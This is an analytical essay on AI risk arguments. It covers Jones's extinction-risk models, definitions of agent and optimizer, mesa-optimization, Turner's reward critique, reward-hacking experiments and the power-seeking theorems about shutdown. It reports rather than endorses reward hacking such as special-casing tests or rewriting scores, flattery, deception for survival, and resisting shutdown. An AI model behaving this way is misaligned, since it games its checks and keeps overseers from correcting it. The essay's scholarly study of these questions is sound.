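People who build advanced AI are also gambling. The economist Charles Jones models that gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), using the same kind of curved utility function but applying it to human consumption. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction, and society has to decide when to stop using it.

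The utility of consuming *c* is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1.

A higher γ means more curvature, and so more risk aversion. The square-root function has a γ of ½, so the square-root AI is less risk-averse than anyone in Jones's calculations. Death has a utility of 0, and the constant *ū* raises the utility of being alive above that. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because Americans consume about $40,000 a year each and a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000.

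As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to further growth. Society should stop when that value, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the annual extinction risk, which is 10 here. With γ = 1, the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, to take it from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With γ = 2, the value of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual extinction risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't start at all with either value of γ. Jones says that both annual risks are "completely made up".

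In the second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, so he doesn't have to guess the actual risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
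| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, as it does for Thornley and MacAskill's AI, so even infinite consumption is worth only a little more than fast growth. Economists call γ a coefficient of risk aversion, but the low thresholds come from Alice's reason, not Bob's. In a talk, Jones (2025) said that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who already live well would rather have more years to enjoy their lives.

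Someone with Bob's reason would get different thresholds from the same model. In the case with γ = 1.01 and 10 percent growth, welfare without AI is 65 percent of welfare with it, so society accepts a risk of up to 35 percent. With Buchak's squared weights, the square of the survival probability has to exceed 0.65, and the threshold falls to about 19 percent. If society instead maximized the average of its worst 10 percent of outcomes, the threshold would be 3.5 percent. Two advisers could therefore agree that society is "risk-averse", use the same growth forecasts and value of life, and still differ tenfold over how much extinction risk to accept.

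In the last column, greater curvature makes people accept more risk rather than less, much as it did for the AI facing shutdown. Longer lives don't lose value the way extra televisions do, so people who care little about further consumption will still accept a large risk of extinction for a large enough cut in their risk of dying from disease. This result assumes that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would reject that assumption, and Jones acknowledges that anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk.

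The results also depend on how much weight the future gets. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the threshold from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect the death rate, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the threshold from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because the longer lives of future people also count for more.

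Society can also pay to make the gamble safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

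## What do "agent" and "optimizer" refer to in a trained system?

Offering an AI payment for not rebelling treats it like an employee, who works for someone else but has their own interests. Economists call the employee an agent and the employer a principal. Philosophers, machine-learning researchers and software salespeople may also call the same AI an agent, but each group would mean something different. Someone who says "advanced AI will be an agent" could therefore mean that it will have a certain product feature, that it will have a mind, or something in between.

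### A delegate, a mind, half of a loop and a product

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that "an agent is someone you pay to assist you." An estate agent is one example. Economists study such relationships because the agent's interests differ from the principal's, and the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. But economists also use the word for anything that makes choices. Naudé describes a study that treated 200 image-classifying networks as utility maximizers for which learning is costly, and predicted their performance with more than 94 percent accuracy. The networks had no principal, so they were agents only in this looser sense.

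Philosophers usually reserve the word "agent" for something that acts on its beliefs and desires. In Donald Davidson's 1963 account, someone who wants tea and believes that the kettle is full acts when that desire and belief cause them to switch it on. Michael Bratman later argued that agents also need intentions, which commit them to further planning. Someone who intends to go to Rome next week has to find a ticket, which merely wanting to see the city doesn't require. Daniel Dennett was more permissive, and attributed beliefs and goals to anything if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Levine applies this view to AI, pointing out that when a system books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

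In reinforcement learning, the agent is just the part of the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. A thermostat could be an agent in this sense. The designer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, and usually counts a robot's motors and the calculation of its reward as part of the environment.

Since about 2025, "AI agent" has also referred to a kind of product. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, such as personal assistants that navigate the internet on their own. A typical product combines a language model with ordinary software. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished.

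| System | Works for someone but has its own interests | Acts on beliefs and intentions | Chooses actions in an environment | Sold as an "AI agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human estate agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a researcher models the job that way | No |
| Thermostat | No | Only as a figure of speech | Yes | No |
| Language model answering one question | It works for a user; whether it has interests is disputed | Disputed | Yes, during reinforcement learning | No |
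| The same model booking a trip with a browser and a credit card | It works for a user; whether it has interests is disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows could describe the same file on the same computer. Connecting a browser makes the model an agent in the commercial sense and may make it more dangerous, but it doesn't give the model any new interests. That companies are building agents therefore doesn't by itself mean they are building things with their own agendas.

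Writers can supply that step openly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economic theory applies to language-model agents because they know things their users don't, and because recent evidence suggests that they acquire goals of their own, such as survival, and will deceive people to pursue them. The paper applies the theory to people who delegate to AI and to AIs that delegate to each other. Levine mentions a real case of delegation between AIs in the break-in at Hugging Face, where hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal from another AI agent, not from any human.

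*We the Doomers*, an essay on the word "agentic", describes how computer scientists and microeconomists developed their ideas of an agent in parallel. The computer scientists mostly wanted to make tasks more efficient and paid little attention to goals, while the economists built their theory around the goals of the person in charge.

### Would a cleverer employee be a worse one?

The economist's sense of "agent" led to a long dispute about whether we can already judge from economics how dangerous AI will be. It began with a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can easily measure. Companies use it to increase profits, which over time comes to mean manipulating customers and regulators. AI advisers convince investors that they are having an impact when they aren't. Systems that seek influence also spread, until one day an automated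 company disappears with the money, or an automated police force defends itself against people trying to shut it down.

Hanson interpreted this as a prediction about agency rents, the extra income that agents can earn because their principals can't see everything. A small example shows how these arise. Suppose a shop owner hires a courier. Driving carefully costs the courier $10 worth of effort and raises the chance of arriving on time from 40 to 80 percent. If the owner could watch the courier drive, $10 would be enough. But the owner sees only whether the parcel is on time, so the owner offers a bonus *b* for punctual deliveries. The courier drives carefully only if

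0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which requires a bonus of at least $25. The courier then earns 0.8 × $25 = $20 on average for $10 worth of effort, so the agency rent is $10.

Hanson expected rents, the gains agents make because we can't fully watch them, to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI agents do twice as much for us, their rents may double, but we are still better off. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more or coordinate more easily, and when results are noisier. The literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Its models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents are still modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

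Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* with a list of child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that agents in economics behave well because institutions punish them if they don't, and that we can't count on institutions to restrain powerful AI. A commenter noted that we can learn little about clever advisers from such examples unless child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult rulers.

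Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined the economic models in detail and asked Christiano what the scenario implied. Christiano expected AIs to earn ordinary agency rents, not unusually high ones, and later use them to gain influence over the future, perhaps by fighting people for it. If a worker saves their wages, buys a gun and shoots their employer, economists don't count the shooting as an agency rent. Hanson and Christiano were therefore partly discussing different things, though Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable given how Christiano had written the scenario.

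They also considered an older scenario, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which an AI does something disastrous that nobody had thought of. In an example from Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Economic models can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which rules out such surprises. In our courier example, the courier can drive carefully or carelessly, but stealing the van isn't an option in the model.

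This also explains why greater intelligence makes no difference in such models. The courier already chooses perfectly between two options, so a more intelligent courier could not do better. The models usually limit what agents can do rather than how well they reason, so it is inaccurate to summarize the reply to Hanson, as people sometimes do, as the objection that economists assume agents of limited intelligence. The models rarely include a principal less capable than the agent. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's.

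The results are also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the shop owner can charge the courier $10 for a late delivery, a bonus of $15 is enough, and the courier's average pay falls to $10. The courier then earns no rent, despite being just as clever and hard to watch. Carlier and Davidson corrected their statement that agents will inevitably earn rents after a reader pointed out a standard model in which they earn none.

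Carlier and Davidson gave less weight to Armstrong's point about enforcement. Most models assume that courts enforce contracts perfectly. This is implausible if an AI can overpower the police, but it may be reasonable for AIs about as clever as humans, and people might stop using AIs that broke their agreements. One commenter doubted that people would notice in time. Another thought that the real "contract" would be the motivation developers build into the AI, so no court would have to enforce it.

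Hanson was unconvinced, because human employers are also often unaware of what their employees could do, and economists would have good reason to model this if it mattered much. Carlier and Davidson answered that a few economists had modelled it, but that the conclusions followed almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. That is a fair defence of simple models, but the model takes as an input the main uncertainty here, which is whether a future AI will have disastrous options that its owners haven't foreseen. Hanson also denied ever having said that the literature was strong evidence against Christiano. He said he had claimed only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has to argue for it.

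Both sides can accept that AIs will sometimes exploit the people they work for. If we apply Chalmers's method and ban the words "agent" and "agency", they still disagree about how likely AIs are to have options that people can neither foresee nor punish. Counting papers about human employees doesn't settle that disagreement.

### Goals that the employer chooses

Economists who write about AI alignment have to change the usual principal-agent problem, as Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom?*. In standard theory, the principal and agent each have fixed goals, and the principal looks for incentives that will get the agent to do what the principal wants. In AI alignment, the principal tries to give the agent its goals. Korinek and Balwit note that they use "agent" both for anything that we can usefully describe as pursuing goals and for whoever carries out a task for a principal.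 By the first definition, a robot can count as an agent while it is working and as a piece of metal when someone recycles it.

Korinek and Balwit think delegation to an AI can go wrong at three points: when people work out what they want, when they convey it to the system, and when the system turns it into actions. In one example, Ted wants a hiring algorithm to be fair, so he leaves race out of its data. The algorithm still reproduces the bias by using names and addresses, and so fails its operator. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It does exactly what he asked, but fails everyone else by making users more politically polarized. An economist would say that Mark's system is aligned with one principal and not with another, so a claim that an AI is aligned needs to specify with whom.

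They add that the two problems are more alike than they look. An employer who can't remove a worker's dislike of hard work offers a bonus instead. But parents and military leaders do try to change what people want, and programmers often have to work around systems they can't redesign.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions we give an AI to an incomplete contract. A contract to buy a crop of peas might not mention what happens if the peas are rotten. Buyers and sellers can fall back on custom or go to court, but a reward function with a gap in it gives the wrong score. A reward function may also reward the wrong kind of thing, because reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*). Someone who wants a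 clean house might reward a robot for vacuuming, and the robot could then get more reward by vacuuming a clean floor all day.

Korinek and Balwit treat an agent's goals and actions as two descriptions of the same thing, because in a given environment we can work out either one from the other. This works only if we also know what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI that recommends one of two treatments and whose goal we know. The AI has learned exactly how patients do on each treatment, including how their results vary with their blood pressure. It now has to recommend treatments for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has seen.

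| Chance of a good result with blood pressure fixed | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| According to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| According to the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would recommend treatment 1 and an AI with the second would recommend treatment 0, though nobody could have told them apart before. Observers can still use Bellot and colleagues' results to rule out some actions in some new situations, but they can learn more by watching the AI in many deliberately altered environments. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that if an agent does well across enough such changes, and we know its utility function, we can infer its causal model of the environment from its behavior. But the theorem doesn't show whether anything inside the agent corresponds to that model, so it supports Dennett's kind of belief better than Davidson's.

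### One step of gradient descent

The machine-learning researcher's "optimizer", the training algorithm, works in small steps. Suppose a program predicts how long a delivery round will take by multiplying the number of stops by a single number, *w*. A round with 2 stops took 6 minutes. The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, is the squared error:

*L*(*w*) = (2*w* − 6)².

If *w* starts at 1, the program predicts 2 minutes and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 4(2*w* − 6), which is −16 at this point, so increasing *w* will reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction, say 0.05:

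*w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

The prediction is now 3.6 minutes and the loss is 5.76. Another step gives *w* = 2.28, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero. The resulting program multiplies its input by about 3. It doesn't compute the loss or look for ways to lower it. The training algorithm did that, so it was the optimizer, and it can now be deleted.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if a trained program is itself an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans, outputs or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. If training produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimizer. For example, a warehouse robot's network might turn camera images directly into steering commands, or it might generate several routes and pick the one it predicts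 will deliver the most parcels. The two networks might steer the robot identically in training, but only the second is a mesa-optimizer. Its internal objective may also differ from the one the designers trained it on. For example, if the packing bench never moved during training, the network might score routes by how close they get to the bench's old position instead of by how many parcels they deliver.

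By this definition, a thing can serve a purpose well without being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. People have optimized it to keep water in, but it doesn't search for anything.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by where it ends up, not by whether it searches internally. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a much smaller set of end points, and returns to its course if something disturbs it. A team of people building a house is an example, since they will repair the roof if a storm blows part of it off. The system includes both the builders and the house, so Flint doesn't need to identify one part as the optimizer. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also qualifies, though it has no objective represented inside it.

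The delivery example shows how these meanings differ. The training process is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because *w* ends up near 3 from any starting value and returns there if someone changes it halfway through. The finished predictor isn't an optimizer in any of the three senses. A program that solves 2*w* = 6 directly finds the best value without searching or making gradual progress, so it doesn't fit neatly under either Hubinger's or Flint's definition. *Defining optimization*, a description of one research agenda, says that the field has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. So the claim that language models are "not optimizers" could easily be true in one sense and false in another.

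### Must a system trained by reward want reward?

Confusing these meanings makes an invalid argument seem valid. The argument is that reinforcement learning maximizes reward and produces agents, so those agents must be trying to maximize reward. It switches from the training algorithm as the maximizer to the trained system as the maximizer. The usual vocabulary makes this switch easy to miss. Naudé reports that AI researchers often use "utility function" and "goal" interchangeably, and lists reward functions among the equivalents of utility functions.

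*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) attacks this argument, which Turner had accepted while writing a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning. A well-known textbook says that a learner finds out what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner replies that we should look at what reward does in the calculation.

Consider a robot that turns left with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts. If θ is 0, the robot turns left half the time. Suppose it turns left and receives a reward of 1. One of the simplest training methods then changes θ by

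step size × reward × (1 − *p*).

With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The reward determines how much θ changes. Afterwards the robot turns left more often, but it has no more information about rewards than before.

For larger systems, Turner claims that reward strengthens whatever processes led to the rewarded action. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. The processes active at that moment probably concern rubbish and bins, so pressing the button strengthens those. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it. It might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to care about buttons instead of putting rubbish in bins.

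Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Training for high reward doesn't necessarily produce such a system, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects will score just as well. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but few people try to have as many as possible. Levine cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues with a similar result. In one, a system learned to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end.

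Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find a policy that earns the highest possible reward. Turner points out that they require the system to keep trying every action, which would quickly destroy a robot in the real world. Turner argues that if such theorems applied to people, a sufficiently pleasant drug on another continent would make everyone travel there.

### What Turner's critics got right

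Critics answered that, in practice, doing the intended task doesn't always earn the most reward. Suppose a grader makes mistakes on 5 percent of answers. A system that always does the task properly scores 95 percent, while one that predicts which answers the grader will accept scores 100 percent. Gradient descent should therefore favour the second system, at least if training ever produces one. The comparison with evolution doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that selection can fail to produce something that pursues what it was selected for.

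A trained system can also learn to look for reward even when the training algorithm is as simple as the one above. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward, and can see its past choices and rewards. If the rewarded lever sometimes changes during training, the network can learn to switch after a few failures, and it will keep doing this after training has ended and its parameters are fixed. A network without this record would keep pulling the old lever. The same algorithm produced both networks, so we can't tell from the algorithm alone whether a system will look for reward.

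Turner allows for some of this. He accepts that a system designed to plan for the highest predicted reward would pursue reward, and he expects intelligent systems to care about reward to some extent, just not primarily. In a footnote, he concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He also says he hadn't yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning begins with a language model. This is now the usual case, and it weakens the example of the rubbish robot. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and test scores before reinforcement learning begins, so processes that refer to them already exist and can be strengthened.

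Turner's point about definitions still holds. Someone who expects a trained system to pursue reward has to give a reason beyond the fact that it was trained with reward.

### What reward hacking shows

Since 2025, people have often cited "reward hacking" by language models as evidence against Turner, but the phrase covers very different behaviours. A model asked to write a working function might instead write one that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers, or it might rewrite the program that records its score. The first is an unintended way to pass the tests, and the model might do it out of habit, because it misunderstood the task, or to look competent. Only the second interferes with the score itself, and even that could be a means to some other goal.

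*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploits that models learn during reinforcement learning from what it calls specification gaming in deployment, where a model exploits flaws in the task a user has given it. The paper tests for this second behaviour in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding, and counts flattery of users as a well-known example. Training may well have caused such behaviour, but a deployed model normally receives no reward for it.

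Models can also behave this way without training on the specific tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models without such training scored high on the reward they could observe but did badly on hidden safety objectives. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this. Some apparently safe behaviour turned out to reflect misunderstanding, so neither good nor bad conduct in these tests reliably shows what a model was pursuing.

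*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of neurons whose activity encodes the expected reward from the model's current position. To find them, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate program that reads the model's internal activity as it writes and predicts whether the final answer will earn the reward. They trained each prediction to agree with the next one, so that the probe had to track changes as the answer developed and couldn't simply learn which questions were easy. This is good evidence that the model's activity contains information about expected reward, but it doesn't by itself show that the model acts to get that reward.

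The most direct test of pursuit comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. A model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell these apart, the researchers trained models on artificial documents that changed the models' beliefs about the grader. A document might suggest, for example, that the grader rewards long answers when users want short ones. The researchers then measured how often each model did what the grader supposedly rewarded and how often it did what users or developers wanted.

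The tendency to side with the grader generally grew during reinforcement learning. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b deliberately trained to reward-hack, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 percent on average, compared with 33 percent in the unmodified model. The 86 percent figure shows that training can produce strong reward-seeking, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training does. The growth during reinforcement learning matters more for Turner's prediction, and it counts against the idea that reward is no part of what a language model pursues. It doesn't yet show that reward becomes the model's main goal, since a model can give weight to a grader's wishes and still have other aims.

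"Reward" also has a different meaning in this experiment, where it refers to the approval of a grader that the model has read about, not the number in the training calculation. The economist's account of an agent with two principals fits this situation well. Developers could influence such a model by changing what it believes about the grader, but they would have less reason to expect good behaviour once it believed that nobody was grading.

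## What do the power-seeking theorems say about the systems people train?

A language model that sides with its grader has something like a goal, though nobody chose it. The last step of the argument for AI risk is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal, chosen or not, would lead a capable system to seek power and resist shutdown. Bostrom supported this idea with examples, and others have since tried to prove it with theorems about optimal policies, which are the policies that earn the most reward on average.

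Whether the theorems succeed depends on which claim they had to prove. Bostrom's official statement is that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) treats the two halves of that statement as separate claims and adds a stronger one.

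- *Goal realization.* Some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

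Thorstad separates three claims about instrumental convergence. The first, goal realization, is that certain things, such as power or money, would help many agents achieve their goals. The second, goal pursuit, is that agents would pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them in ways that lead to existential catastrophe. Thorstad uses himself as an example. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Many writers define instrumental convergence as the first claim and then rely on the second when they predict what AI will do, but the argument for an existential catastrophe needs the third.

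### A robot, a shutdown button and a room

The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner later argued that training with reward needn't produce a system that wants reward. In the paper's model, the world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which state it is in, and a reward function gives each state a number. Turner and colleagues fix everything except the reward function and study what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

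Suppose a robot in a corridor can either press a button that shuts it down permanently or go through a one-way door into a room, where it can stay forever by the window or by the shelf. Each of these three end states has a random reward between 0 and 1. The robot maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever end state has the highest reward. That is shutdown a third of the time, so the robot enters the room under two thirds of random reward functions.

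Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the best reward that an agent could get from a state onwards, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the highest total reward attainable from state *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less, with a reward *t* steps away counting for γ*ᵗ* of its full value. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change it. E is the average over reward functions. The fraction at the front turns the total into a reward per step, so an agent that could get 0.6 at every future step scores 0.6.

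A robot that has shut down has only one possible future, whose reward averages 1/2. A robot by the window can stay there or move to the shelf, so it can choose the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. The robot therefore has more power by the window than after shutting down.

These figures depend on the rewards being random. If we were sure that the robot got a reward only for being shut down, the same formula would give shutdown a power of 1 and the room a power of 0. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on beliefs about the rewards, so they took any reward function and counted the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 can be arranged in six ways.

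| Shutdown | Window | Shelf | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Shutdown |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Shutdown |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Room |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Room |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Room |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Room |

The robot prefers the room in four of the six arrangements, and the count would be the same for any three different rewards. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the window turns each arrangement that favours shutdown into a different arrangement that favours the room, so at least as many arrangements favour the room as favour shutdown. The arrangements in which the shelf has the highest reward also favour the room, so the room has a majority.

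This proof works because the room contains a copy of what shutdown offers, which is one place to stay for ever. In general, Turner and colleagues' symmetry condition requires the futures open to the agent after one choice to include a copy of those open after the other, once we swap the labels of some pairs of states. "Most" then means that, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first choice as favour the second. If the room had only one place to stay, the count would be three to three, and "most" would hold in both directions. The majority is strict only if the larger set of futures includes something extra that could be worth choosing.

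The more end states an agent can reach, the fewer reward functions make shutdown the best one. With 1,000 other end states, shutdown is best for only one random reward function in 1,001. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one final screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents that care about average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

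### Optimal policies and trained networks

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told Turner in an online discussion that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. If human brains were optimal for having descendants, Ngo argued, we would probably be born knowing vast amounts, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict how people behave. Turner replied that researchers often train systems with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He also said that simple models are a good place to start, as when a physicist treats a cow as a sphere.

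Ngo answered that those proofs cover programs that store a separate entry for every state, not neural networks, and that nobody uses such programs for serious tasks. He thought an optimal policy of this kind was more like a cheat sheet than a skill. He also said that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could safely say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, wasn't going to take over the world.

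Turner defended his approach at the time, but later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring the objection was "a serious error" that had made his work much less useful. He no longer thinks optimal policies for a reward function are a good guide to the systems that training produces. He did not retract the proofs, which are still valid, and he still thinks the theorems offer interesting insight into systems that plan using an internal utility function.

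In the original paper, Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In an appendix, they point out that although some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore suggest measuring an agent's power by the best policy it knows about. By that measure, an agent may gain more power from a few options it understands than from a larger number it doesn't know how to reach.

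In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a sequel that assumes retargetability instead of optimality. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function, redirects it from one outcome to another. Suppose the robot in the corridor considers only two of the three end states, picked at random, and chooses the better one. It considers shutdown two thirds of the time and prefers it in half of those cases, so it still shuts down for only a third of random reward functions. A robot that always chose the lowest reward would shut down equally often. Neither robot is optimal, but both are retargetable, because swapping the rewards of two states also swaps how often each robot ends up in them.

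This is an improvement, because training is retargetable too. The same method can produce a robot that goes to the window or one that switches itself off. But retargetability also lets developers choose between them. The theorem counts the available settings and doesn't show which ones developers will use or what goals the trained system will have. Turner has said that the first paper strongly encourages the mistake of treating reward as the trained system's goal, and that the sequel encourages it less.

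### Power over what?

An agent can be powerful in Turner and colleagues' sense without dominating anybody. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a similar notion of power and imagines some friends ordering pizza together. If any of them suggested a topping, the others would defer, so each friend has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but leaves it to future work to show when a power-seeking agent would also try to disempower others.

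Turner and colleagues likewise say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower other agents. They only conjecture that optimal policies for agents that care about the distant future tend to gather resources at others' expense. If we restate the theorem without the word "power", as Chalmers's method recommends, it shows that most rearrangements of the rewards favour moving to places with a wider range of possible futures, but it doesn't address whether anyone would lose control.

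Even in this mild sense, the definitions don't guarantee that optimal policies seek power. In a variant of a counterexample by Turner and colleagues, an agent can go to a lounge or straight to an office. The office leads to two desks where the agent can stay, and from the lounge it can either stay or walk on to the office. The lounge therefore gives access to three end states and has a power of 3/4, while the office gives access to two and has a power of 2/3. But if one of the desks has the highest reward, going through the lounge only delays the agent. Going straight to the office is therefore optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, although the office gives the agent less power.

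Thorstad's first challenge, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorem is about the wrong part of the argument. It supports the claim that an AI with goals that would disempower humanity would also resist shutdown. That helps answer people who say we could simply switch such an AI off, but it doesn't show that AIs will have such goals. An AI that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals might have goals such as benefiting humanity or saving the whales.

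This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence of catastrophic goal pursuit, though it slightly understates what Turner and colleagues proved. Their result about shutdown covers most rearrangements of any reward function, including one that rewards saving whales, so it isn't limited to AIs with dangerous goals. If real AIs avoided shutdown in this way, people would find it harder to correct even a fairly harmless AI that had gone wrong.

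### Ten harmless places to stay

Second, Thorstad questions whether the threat is durable, meaning hard to fix. Suppose the shutdown button is replaced with a door to Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the robot does things like counting sheep. It can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot's other option is still the room with two places to stay, there are 12 end states, and the best one is in Dreamland for 10 out of 12 random reward functions. By the reasoning that made the robot avoid shutdown, it will now tend to choose Dreamland.

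Dreamland also gives the robot more power. The best of ten random rewards, one for each kind of sheep, averages 10/11, or about 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the room. A robot that locks itself in Dreamland for ever is therefore seeking power by Turner and colleagues' definition.

Thorstad thinks that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they reply that a clever AI would see that the ten states are practically the same and value them similarly, they can no longer rely on counting states. Thorstad is rightly very sympathetic to that reply. If the AI gives all ten states the same reward, Dreamland is best for only a third of random reward functions, just like shutdown. The share can be anywhere from a third to five sixths, depending on how finely we divide up the states and how similar their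 rewards are.

A defender of the counting argument could reply that the world outside contains many outcomes that a goal might distinguish between, and that Dreamland doesn't. That seems right for most goals people might give an AI, but the reply depends on an assumption about which goals are likely, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

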